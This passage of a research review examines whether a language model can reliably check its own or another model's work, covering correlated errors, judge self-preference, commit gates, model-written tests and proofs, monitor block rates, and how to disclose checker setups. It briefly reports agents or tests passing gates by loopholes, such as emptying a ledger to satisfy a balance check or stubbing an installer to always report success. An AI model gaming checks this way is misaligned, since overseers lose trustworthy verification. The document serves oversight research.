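These models were small and did the tasks rather than checking each other's work, so the results apply most directly to a checker that solves the task itself and compares answers. A further test with a much stronger first agent, xAI's Grok 4.5, produced few failures. Both agents failed on 33 of 1,901 missions, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent. But the second agent failed every time Grok did, and bad handovers would also produce that pattern. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against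 comparing the size of this effect with the others.

### Why overlap and odds ratio can disagree

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that joint failure would be highest for two instances of one model, lower for two models from one developer, and lowest for models from different developers. Contrary to the last part of this prediction, the overlap was higher with the different developer's model (79%) than with the same developer's smaller model (74%).

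Ministral 8B was the weakest of the three models. It failed alone on 757 missions, while Gemma failed alone on 225. These lone failures lower the overlap because they increase the number of missions on which at least one agent failed, but they do not make the second agent any better at succeeding where the first failed.

As an extreme case, suppose the first agent fails on 10 of 100 missions, and the second fails on the same 10 and on 30 others. The second agent never succeeds where the first fails, but the overlap in their failures is only 10 out of 40, or 25%, which looks like high independence.

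The odds ratio avoids this distortion. It divides the odds that the second agent fails when the first has failed by the odds that it fails when the first has succeeded. A value of 1 means the failures are independent. By this measure, the first agent's failures were clearly less associated with those of either substitute than with those of another instance of Mistral Small. The difference between the two substitutes was small enough to be due to chance. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that changing the model reduced joint failure and that changing the developer as well made no reliable further difference. They tested only one substitute from the same developer and one from another, so the result is weak evidence about developers in general.

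The equivalent of a checker's miss rate is how often the second agent fails on the missions where the first has failed. Neither measure gives this rate, but it can be calculated from the published counts. It is 92% for the same model, 97% for Ministral and 87% for Gemma. Switching to Gemma, a model of similar ability, lowered the rate by about 5 points, while switching to the weaker Ministral raised it by about as much, even though Ministral had the lowest overlap.

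### Reviews by another developer's model

In Song's experiment with planted errors, described in the previous section, three models from two other developers (GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash) also reviewed Claude Opus 4.6's work. The table compares reviewers that were given only the artifact.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
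| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

None of the outside reviewers differed significantly from Claude in F1. GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors than Claude but also raised more unfounded complaints. Gemini Flash found fewer errors, so having different weights did not make up for being a weaker reviewer.

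Combining reviewers from different models made a clearer difference. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together matched 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two fresh reviews by Claude matched 64, a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). Adding a third reviewer, Gemini Pro, raised the total to only 87.

GPT-5.4 also found more errors on its own, so the mixed pair's better result may not have come from its members being different. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4 on the 145 errors for which no session had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews matched 76, which is not a significant difference. A team could have got much of the benefit by using the reviewer that found the most errors.

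The advantage also depends on which runs are combined. Claude's three fresh reviews matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the headline figure of 85 is higher because it includes the best of them. Across all combinations, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

Even the mixed pair's misses were correlated. In the main comparison, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, they would have had about 54 in common, but they had 65. As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, some errors were probably hard for any reviewer.

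Claude scored higher than GPT-5.4 on code, with an F1 of 40.7% compared with 29.8%, but lower on technical tutorials, with 24.5% compared with 40.7%. Every outside reviewer beat every same-model condition on the tutorials, though Song did not test these differences for significance.

A model with different weights also has different false beliefs. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training, using a keyword-based classification that nobody confirmed by hand. In most of these, the reviewer wrongly claimed that an unfamiliar feature or tool did not exist. In the sales summary example, an outside checker with an outdated belief about the date library could reject a correct patch.

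According to Song's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors. They therefore presumably include none caused by false beliefs in its weights, which are the errors a same-model reviewer should be worst at catching. Song also has no record of which files GPT-5.4 could read during its reviews, although none of GPT-5.4's findings mention the list of planted errors.

Song partly tested natural errors using ReaLMistake, a public collection of mistakes in older models' answers. One review by the model that wrote the answers and one by Claude 3 Opus found 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the model that wrote them (confidence interval −1.2 to 2.2). Adding the outside reviewer caught more of GPT-4's errors but fewer of Llama 2's. False alarms rose and fell with the errors found, which suggests that the outside reviewer was partly just stricter or more lenient.

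### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the checker helps only if it does not repeat the proposer's mistakes. The evidence in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looks discouraging. The paper compares the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

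Models from the same company agreed more often on their wrong answers, as did models with the same base architecture. On the second leaderboard, sharing a company added about 7 percentage points to this agreement, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so they compare the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

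similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, two independent models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 65.3% of them, with both right on 64% and both making the same mistake on 1.3%. If two models with the same accuracy agree on 80% instead, their similarity is 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than expected of independent models and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, which distinguishes a confident answer from a near guess.

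Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their benchmarks. The expected agreement assumes that all questions are equally hard, so varying difficulty could produce some similarity by itself. The researchers found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major cause of the trend.

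Both studies also found that models overrate models similar to themselves. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This exaggerated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, particularly those from the same company, because the judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. In Goel and colleagues' test, judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct, although on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model's accuracy was 41% and the Llama model's was 51%.

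Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one model's self-consistent errors, the wrong answers it gives every time, recurred consistently in another. This seems to clash with the findings above, but the three studies counted different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Cases counted | What counts as sharing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Questions that both models get wrong | Choosing the same wrong option | 60% on Helm (33% by chance) |
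| Goel and colleagues | All questions | Choosing the same option more often than accuracy predicts | Rises with accuracy |
| Tan and colleagues | One model's self-consistent errors | The error recurs consistently in the other model | 9.6% |

Kim and colleagues leave out questions that the second model gets right, while Tan and colleagues count them as errors that did not recur. Suppose one model makes 100 errors. A second model gets 75 of those questions right and 25 wrong, and 15 of its wrong answers match the first model's. Kim and colleagues' measure would give 60% (15 of 25). But only 15% of the first model's errors recur in the second, and if the second model makes 10 of these 15 errors every time, only 10% recur consistently. Both findings can therefore hold for the same two models.

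The answer format also contributes to the difference. Two models choosing among three wrong options will often pick the same one by chance, and one option may be especially tempting. In Tan and colleagues' study, the models answered in their own words, so far more wrong answers were possible.

The usefulness of a checker that solves the question itself depends on how often it would repeat the proposer's mistake. This is the chance that it is wrong when the proposer is, multiplied by the chance that it then gives the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' 60% is an average of the second factor only. As models improve, the first factor can fall while the second rises. If the first goes from 50% to 25% and the second from 40% to 60%, the share of the proposer's mistakes that the checker repeats drops from 20% to 15%. Shared errors can therefore become less common even though more capable models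 agree more often when both are wrong.

The 9.6% figure suggests that a different model would avoid most of the self-consistent errors that a same-model checker would repeat. Another call to the proposer's own model would repeat nearly all of them, because Tan and colleagues selected errors that this model repeated. Applying this selection only to the first model also exaggerates the contrast between the two. The 9.6% is also not an outside checker's miss rate, because a checker that would have answered correctly may still accept a persuasive wrong answer.

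### How capability confounds the comparisons

Changing the checker's weights usually changes its ability too. GPT-5.4 may have found more of Song's planted errors because it was a better reviewer, and Ministral 8B's failures overlapped with Mistral Small's partly because Ministral failed so often overall. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this difference in ability the most serious threat to their conclusions. It affects the comparison with Gemma least, because Gemma and the second instance of Mistral Small failed at almost the same rate, but Bhardwaj and colleagues did not design the experiment to match the models in ability.

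The proposer's ability also affects how well a checker performs. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model check answers from all 15. When the proposer was stronger, the checkers missed many more errors but accepted right answers only slightly more often. Stronger models' errors are presumably subtler, or part of more convincing solutions.

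Weak proposers' errors are easier to catch, so checking narrowed the gap between weak and strong proposers. Filtering both models' answers with the same checker closed about three quarters of the accuracy gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B. A stronger checker did not always help. When strong proposers answered the easiest and hardest questions, GPT-4o was little better as a checker than Qwen2.5 7B, because neither improved accuracy much.

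This offers another explanation for part of Lu and colleagues' results. A strong model's own errors come from a strong proposer, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker proposers, whose errors are easier to catch. Its miss rate could therefore be higher on its own answers even if sharing weights had no effect.

Verifier gain is also hard to interpret because it can never exceed the proposer's error rate. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gains 35 points with a proposer that is right 40% of the time, but less than 8 with one that is right 90% of the time. A strong model that checks itself always has a strong proposer, so this limit will also keep its gain small. Lu and colleagues averaged over proposers of different accuracy and did not hold accuracy fixed.

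A crossed design, in which two models each check their own errors and the other's, can separate these effects. The following miss rates are invented to illustrate the calculation.

| Checker | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 30% |
| Model B | 20% | 20% |

A's miss rate is 20 points higher than B's on A's errors and 10 points higher on B's errors. Shared weights may not account for the whole 20-point gap, since A also misses more of B's errors, where sharing weights should put B at a disadvantage. Subtracting the second gap from the first leaves 10 points. If the effects of A's general leniency and the difficulty of each model's errors simply add up, neither can explain this remainder. It is the combined effect of sharing weights in the two same-model pairings, so if both are equally affected, sharing weights raises the miss rate by 5 points in each.

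Roytburg and colleagues made a similar correction when measuring self-preference. They replaced a judge's inferior answer with another model's, which removed most of the apparent effect. Lu and colleagues collected the data this calculation needs, verdicts for every pairing of their 21 models, but reported them as averages for self-checking, same-family and cross-family pairs.

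## Checks that bring in outside evidence

A team can use the same model as the checker and give it evidence that the model did not produce, such as the result of running the program, a proof checker's result, a measurement, an independent document or a person's answer. A checker with different weights has learned different errors, but it may still use the same wrong data as the proposer.

Outside evidence can prevent a shared failure because it depends on something other than the model's weights. In the date library example, the checker can reject the patch when a test run shows that the sales of 31 January are missing from the total, even if it would make the same mistake about the library as the proposer. In Han's terms, the error's chance of passing the check (α) can fall well below 1 even though the weights are the same. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because the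 test result adds information that was not in the proposer's session.

The evidence helps only if it is free of the fault that misled the proposer, and only if the checker can interpret it.

### Changing the model and changing the source

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a second check helps when it uses a different model, a different data source or both. A commit gate decides whether an agent may carry out an action that changes a system, such as restarting a job or altering access rights. Suppose an agent proposes to change the structure of a database, which requires approval. Someone has withdrawn the approval, but the cached copy the agent reads still shows it. A checker that reads the same copy will also find a valid approval.

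Each scenario in the benchmark has three views of the system. The proposer reads view A. View A′ is a second interface to the same upstream data, and view B is a separately maintained copy with its own delays. The researchers generated 2,880 scenarios from 48 task templates and kept 16 of those templates for the final test. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-8B made the proposals.

All four arrangements used two calls, one for each check. In the first check, Qwen3-4B always read A′. In the second, either Qwen3-4B or Phi-4-mini, a model from a different family, read either A′ or B. The gate approved an action only if both checks approved it. The table shows how many of the 849 unsafe proposals each arrangement approved.

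| Second check | Reads the same source (A′) | Reads the independent source (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model as the first check | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model family | 62.9% | 22.9% |

A single call to Qwen3-4B on A′ approved 75.0% of unsafe proposals, so asking the same model again about the same data did little to stop them. Changing only the model lowered this approval rate by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.8 to 21.5), and changing only the data source lowered it by 40.9 points (33.1 to 47.9).

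Part of the improvement from Phi-4-mini came from its strictness. When it read B, it rejected 62.8% of safe proposals, while Qwen3-4B rejected 26.5%. With both the checker and the source changed, the gate reached the task's goal safely in 27.5% of scenarios, compared with 45.3% when only the source changed.

### Stale data and degraded sources

The benefit of the independent source depended on which data were faulty. The table compares scenarios where A and A′ shared stale upstream data with scenarios where every source was stale.

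| Stale data | Same model, same source | Different model, same source | Same model, independent source | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 91.5% | 81.7% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| All sources | 87.4% | 75.3% | 80.5% | 41.4% |

When only the shared data were stale, B usually showed the change that A and A′ had missed. When all sources were stale, including B, changing the source helped less than changing the model. Changing both still lowered the approval rate to 41.4%, though Phi-4-mini's strictness may account for some of the drop.

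The benchmark cannot rank the two remedies in general, because Zheng and colleagues built it around faulty data. Most unsafe proposals were unsafe because the system had changed and the proposer's data did not show it, a problem that a fresher source directly addresses. The researchers got much the same result when they replaced the models with simple rules whose errors were independent by design. Two different rule-based checkers approved 65.9% of unsafe proposals with a shared source and 22.8% with an independent one. If the data had always been right and the models had misunderstood the tasks, B would have repeated what A′ already showed, and changing the model might have been the better remedy.

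The experiment also does not test a checker that has the same weights as the proposer. Other models generated the proposals, so "same model" here means the two checks used the same model.

The independent source did not help in a further test on questions about financial tables. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. Qwen3-4B approved 17% of the unsafe answers when it read a corrupted table and 20% when it read the correct one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that an independent source matters only if the checker can use it competently. Their checkers had about 4 billion weights each, so larger models might make better use of the evidence.

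Giving the evidence to the proposer was not enough either. The proposer revised each of 192 unsafe proposals after seeing another view, but 92.2% were still unsafe with A′ and 69.8% with B, so the system still needed a gate to stop the unsafe proposals.

### Evidence that goes out of date

Evidence can be correct when the checker reads it but wrong by the time the agent acts. Zheng and colleagues tested this on a real database by having another program change the data between the last check and the action. In 36 such episodes, every gate that relied only on model checks let through the same 12 unsafe actions, whichever source it used.

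An *atomic guard* prevents this by testing the conditions and making the change in one indivisible database step. A guard that covered every condition allowed no unsafe action in 216 episodes, and the agent completed 81% of its tasks safely. A partial guard that did not check approval still allowed actions whose approval had been revoked. The researchers recommend a full guard over additional model checks wherever the database can test every condition itself.

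### Tests that repeat the proposer's mistake

A software test compares what a program did with what it should have done. Running the program shows what it did, but someone has to specify what it should have done. If the proposer's model does this, the program and the test can share the same error.

Suppose the accounting rule is that the January summary covers sales "up to 31 January", and the company means to include that day. The test data contain a sale of £100 on 30 January and one of £50 on 31 January, so the correct total is £150. The function leaves out the last day and returns £100. The table shows three ways this could happen and whether the test reveals the error in each case.

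| The model's mistake | Source of the expected total | Expected | Returned | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks the library includes the last day | The model, which reads the rule correctly | £150 | £100 | Fails and exposes the fault |
| It thinks the rule excludes 31 January | The model, which misreads the rule again | £100 | £100 | Passes and hides the fault |
| It thinks the rule excludes 31 January | The company's accounts | £150 | £100 | Fails and exposes the fault |

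In the first case, the same model can write both the function and the test, because running the code shows how the library behaves. In the second case, the program also runs correctly, but the test's expected total comes from the same misreading of the rule as the function, so the test adds no evidence about what the company wanted. Tests written by the proposer's model can therefore correct its false beliefs about how code behaves, but not its misreading of the rule.

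A test run also provides evidence only about the parts that actually ran. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj and colleagues describe an installer whose test replaced the computer's Python installation with a stand-in that always reported success. Many real systems refuse that kind of installation, so the installer failed for users even though the test passed.

### Whether a fresh context is enough for writing tests

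Sion and April asked whether a separate context is enough or whether the tester must also be a different model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and tested its own work. The same model then wrote new tests in a fresh context, first from the specification alone and then with the code in view. GPT-5.5 did the same for comparison. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services containing a total of 46 planted faults, and repeated the whole procedure five times.

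| Author of the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder, in its own session | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh context | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.5 in a fresh context | 85.1% |

Tests from the fresh context caught 11 faults more often than the builder's own tests did and one less often, and the two did equally well on the other 34 (p = 0.006). In one service, for example, a repeated payment request had to count as a repeat even if the customer had started a new session. The builder programmed this correctly but never tested it. Its tests missed a fault that broke this rule, and a similar fault, in all five runs, while the tests from the fresh context caught them in 6 of 10 attempts.

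Sion and April conclude that a separate context strengthened the evidence more than a separate model did. But they compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may simply have written weaker tests. The study shows that a fresh context can make tests more complete. It leaves open whether a fresh context is enough when the model has misunderstood the specification, because the builder's programs were correct in every run and so its code and tests never shared a misreading.

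The fresh context did reveal some ambiguities. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one specification, including whether a case-insensitive search should also ignore case in letters outside the English alphabet. The same-model tester, which saw only the specification, raised this question in four of five runs, while the builder never did.

Tests written in a fresh context can also be wrong. The researchers' test software contained an error that made many valid tests fail. Even after they corrected for it, a rule that blocked release on any failed test would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 cases.

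Other studies disagree about how good model-written tests are. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that they caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the model was given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that trigger the faults. Since the model already had the right inputs, many of the missed faults were presumably due to wrong or missing expected results in the tests.

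*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), on the other hand, reports that model-written tests caught 69% of 29 historical bugs in Python projects, while human-written tests caught 17.2%. People probably wrote most of that faulty code, so the model was not checking its own mistakes. Bugs in a project's history have often got past its existing tests, which puts the human-written tests at a disadvantage. Neither result isolates the effect of having the same model write both the code and the tests.

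A team can give the model an external list of requirements so that the choice of tests depends less on the model. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends writing a specification and turning each clause into a test, because such tests cover the invalid inputs and edge cases that a model tends to miss.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so its result does not depend on a language model's weights. But it can show only that a program satisfies a formal specification, and someone has to translate the user's request into that specification. In the example, the model could write a formal rule that excludes 31 January and then produce a valid proof that its function satisfies that rule.

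Such mistranslations occur in practice. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audits specifications in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and attributes the defects in 21 problems to misinterpretation of the task. Some generated specifications had passed a formal equivalence check, and their defects were discovered only when Claude tried to prove that programs satisfied them.

A model that sees the code before writing the specification may also copy the code's faults into it. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that models wrote for incorrect programs. Some wrongly accepted the program, usually because they followed the faulty code instead of the written requirement, and less often because they were too weak to exclude the fault. Such false acceptances were much rarer than other failures, but they defeat the purpose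 of the proof. These results support Sion and April's practice of having the tester write its first checks before it sees the code.

*claimcheck* (Amster and Baker, 2026) tests a specification by translating it back into English. The model that translates it never sees the original requirement, so it cannot just copy the requirement's wording. A second model then judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. The two steps have separate contexts, but both rely on language models, which could share a misreading.

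*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests specifications on inputs that programming contestants wrote to break one another's solutions. These inputs are outside evidence because they come from people looking for errors in real programs.

### When a model writes the checking code

A deterministic gate is a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict for the same work. It does not run on the proposer's weights, but a model may have written its code, and any mistakes in that code remain until someone fixes them.

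Bhardwaj and colleagues found several such mistakes in their own gates. One gate checked that a company's ledger balanced and that every transaction had a category. An agent could pass it by deleting every entry, because an empty ledger has zero debits, zero credits and no uncategorized transactions.

Another gate looked for invented legal citations. It built its search pattern from a list of known law reports and compared each match with that list. A citation to a series not on the list never matched the pattern, so the document passed. Invented citations are particularly likely to name such a series.

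After the researchers repaired their gates, none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work got through. When they damaged work in new ways without changing the gates, 14 of 60 pieces passed. The first result showed only that the gates could catch the kinds of damage that had guided the repairs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that a model with a blind spot could both omit a case from its work and write a gate that doesn't check for that case. They propose measuring this effect by comparing how much of one model's faulty work passes gates written by that model with how much passes gates written by another, but they have not run the experiment.

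If a system accepts work only when both a deterministic gate and a model checker approve it, it cannot accept more wrong outputs than the gate alone would. This holds however unreliable the model is, because everything the system accepts has also passed the gate. However, the system may reject more correct work than the gate alone would.

*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) measured a model and a gate separately. The model, which had 4 billion weights, had to determine from a written requirement which sensor channel a machine should use and whether to reverse the channel's sign. The gate released a plan only if fixed language rules could derive both facts from the text. On 22 tasks that had no valid answer, the model invented a finished plan 21 times, and the gate rejected all 21. The gate released 83 plans in the main test, none of them wrong, and 146 in later tests,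 one of them wrong. The model contributed little to the main test's result, since the system released the same 83 plans without it.

### Training the checker on outside labels

Outside evidence can also enter through training. Training on expert judgments changes the checker's weights and so affects every later verdict, whereas a test result in the context informs only one. The proposer and checker may still share those weights, but the weights now reflect evidence that the model did not produce.

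Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, applied this to mathematical proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians then scored a sample of these as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The researchers trained a checker to predict the scores, with a reward of

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

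when the response had the required format.

A checker could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaw. So mathematicians also graded the checker's explanations, and the researchers used those grades to train a second checker that judges whether the reported flaws are real. Adding its judgment to the reward raised the average quality of the explanations from 0.85 to 0.96, as measured by the second checker, without making the predicted scores less accurate.

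The researchers then trained a proposer to write proofs that the checker would accept and to assess its own proofs accurately. Before this training, a model that wrote and assessed a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws.

The final model both wrote and checked the proofs. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and used the reported flaws to write improved versions. It stopped when one proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the best proofs. The model fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates.

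The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. This is good evidence that a model can learn to check itself well where experts have supplied labels. But it comes from only 24 contest problems, and contest scores do not measure the checker's miss rate. Some of the paper's other results, including the comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 school-level contest problems, are weaker evidence because the trained checker did the grading rather than a person.

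Shao and colleagues also stopped using outside evidence in the last two rounds of training, when they replaced the mathematicians' labels with automatic ones. The system checked each new proof many times and labelled it correct unless a check found a flaw that further checks confirmed. A proof whose only error was one the model always overlooks would therefore be labelled correct, and training on that label could reinforce the model's tendency to overlook it. The researchers report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment.

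### What a person can add

A person can tell a checker what the user wanted, which running the program cannot reveal, but this helps only if the answer is right. In İşcan's system, the gate could prompt the user for a missing fact, and it treated the reply as true. When İşcan supplied deliberately wrong replies, the system released a plan in 169 of 431 cases. The gate could reject a wrong reply only if the written requirement independently limited the possible answers.

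İşcan simulated the users, and the other experiments also lack evidence about real reviewers. Zheng and colleagues assumed that any decision passed to a person would be safe. Sion and April let a person decide whether to release software, but note that researchers still need to test whether a report on the evidence helps people make better decisions than ordinary test results do.

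## How to disclose that the checker and the proposer are the same model

If a developer writes only that an output passed review, the reader can't tell whether the check was a database query, a different model, or the same model as the proposer in a new context. These checks can have very different miss rates, so the reader needs to know how the output was checked as well as the result.

### What developers already disclose

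In September 2026, Anthropic gave one such account in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It includes an index of how much of the company's own AI research Claude performs, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic worked from internal records such as Slack messages. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work reaching this level rose from below 1% in February to 26% by August.

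Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings and acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. This disclosure helps readers consider how the rater may have affected the results. If the rater overstates Claude's role by the same proportion every month, the 26% is too high, but the relative growth is still accurate. If a newer version of the rater produced the August figure, some of the growth could come from changing the rater.

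The earlier *Economic Index report* (Anthropic, January 2026) measured how people use Claude by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts, including how successful Claude had been. This is far from a sealed context, because the grader also reads whatever the assistant wrote about its own success. The grades affect other results, since Anthropic uses the success rates to estimate how much of each occupation's work Claude can perform. If the grader put the success rate on some job's tasks at 80% when the true rate was 60%, the estimate for that job would be a third too high.

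Anthropic also found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and compared this with well-known evaluations of long tasks. The comparison supports the finding that success rates fall, but not the rates themselves, because a lenient grader could give higher rates that fall in the same way.

DeepSeek's 2025 paper on DeepSeekMath-V2 is a third example. Shao and colleagues reported which proofs mathematicians had graded and which results came from the trained checker, so readers can weigh the two kinds of result differently.

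A reader needs to know both who ran an evaluation and who or what did the grading, because the first doesn't determine the second. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) labels the evaluations that third parties performed. An outside organisation could still use Claude to grade Claude, and a developer could have people grade its own model.

Activity figures also don't measure a checker's quality, though they can appear to. Anthropic reported that a monitor examined more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached people. A monitor with that block rate may have caught every harmful decision or only a tenth of them. To find out, someone would have to check the decisions it allowed for harmful ones.

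An outside assessor can also disclose the limits of its own assessment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see which parts of the argument they have to take on trust.

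Organisations make these choices voluntarily. According to Business Today, Anthropic names the lack of standardised methods as a difficulty for such measurements. Ghanem argues that two firms can meet the criteria of IEEE 1012 while licensing the same model. If so, compliance with the standard would not reveal that they share a model.

### What a useful disclosure contains

The table lists seven items, with example entries for the sales patch. The last column shows which items draw directly on a source and which are inferences. The list as a whole is also an inference.

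| Item | Example entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both models and their versions | The same model for both calls, with the version that the provider returned for each | Song's account of what the session records lacked |
| Other things they share | CLAUDE.md, the date library's manual and the test database | Ghanem's list of shared dependencies |
| What the checker saw | The user's request word for word and the patch, but none of the conversation | Song's account of missing prompts |
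| Attempts and failed calls | The checker rejected two patches and accepted the third, and no call failed | Inference from the effect of retries |
| Who wrote the tests | The same model, after reading the patch | Inference from Sion and April's argument about shared misreadings |
| Outside checks | The function's total for January matched the company's accounts | Inference from the experiments with independent data |
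| Miss rate on the proposer's own errors | 12 of 50, or 24% (95% interval 14% to 37%) | Ghanem's case for measuring each pair |

The model version should come from the software that made the call. Song recorded which model each outside review had requested, but not which one the provider had served. Asking the checker to name itself would be worse, because the record would depend on the checker's answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues use the term *self-attestation* for a fault in which an exacting test relies on a value supplied by the thing being tested. They found three cases in their own software, including one in which the gate itself supplied the record of which gate had run.

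Ghanem divides what two roles can share into six parts:

- the training data
- the model's lineage
- the training procedure and vendor
- the tools and context
- the method of verification
- the standard against which the check judges the work

Two calls to the same weights share the first three items on Ghanem's list completely, so naming the model discloses them, but the team still has to describe the other three. Ghanem suggests auditing the configuration to find shared tools and context, and having whoever owns the requirement review the specification. His list also shows why "a different vendor's model" is an incomplete description, since vendors typically train on overlapping public data.

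The exact prompt matters because a small change in it can give the checker information it was not meant to have. Song published the prompts from the experiment's main script, but has no record of what the same-model reviewers received. A team can avoid this gap by saving the checker's whole context, or at least a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. Similarly, when Bhardwaj and colleagues had five models write defects to test their gates, they linked each defect to a hash of exactly what the model that wrote it had been given.

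When a system stops at the first acceptance, each retry gives a wrong answer another chance to pass, whereas in Han's chains an output has to pass every check. Suppose a task is beyond the proposer, so that every attempt is wrong, and the checker accepts 20% of wrong attempts. If the system allows five attempts and the verdicts are independent, it releases a wrong answer 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). A statement that the checker accepted the patch is therefore incomplete without the number of patches it rejected first.

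Failed calls can also be mistaken for approvals. Song found 14 calls to outside reviewers that had crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output but were recorded as reviews with no findings. A deployed system that treats an empty list of findings as approval would release the work after such a failure. These calls also affected Song's results, because withholding the user's request raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 by 3.0 points when Song excluded them, but by only 0.9 points when Song counted them as zero.

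### How to measure a particular pair

The miss rate is the only item in the table that requires an experiment. The team takes a random sample of the proposer's real outputs and gets a judgement of each one from outside the model, for instance from an expert or from production data. Whoever makes that judgement should not see the checker's verdict. Bhardwaj and colleagues deliberately damage good work and set each label before any gate runs. They prove that when the gate is a test suite, treating damage as harmless if the system under test did not detect it reduces the measured miss rate to zero.

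The sample has to include outputs that the checker accepted, because every error the checker missed is among them. Suppose the checker accepted 900 outputs and rejected 100. The team inspects all 100 rejections and finds that 60 were wrong. It also inspects a random 300 of the accepted outputs and finds 6 errors, which suggests about 18 errors among all 900. The estimated miss rate is 18 out of 78, or 23%. Without scaling up the 6, the team would get 6 out of 66, or 9%. The 95% interval for the 23% estimate is wide, roughly 12% to 39%, because the estimate depends on only six observed misses.

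The checker must run as it does in production, with the same prompt, documents, tools and limit on retries. The patch must also appear in the same place as in production, because Khullar and colleagues found that a monitor can do well on other models' patches but worse on those it has just written. If the system acts only on "accept" or "reject", an accepted error counts as a miss, even if the checker's comments describe the fault.

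Scoring comments requires more care than scoring verdicts. Song's program gave a finding three points for naming the right line, and a match needed only two. A reviewer could therefore get credit for finding an error by complaining about something else on the same line. Song did not check the matches by hand. A team that scores comments should have a person read at least a sample of them.

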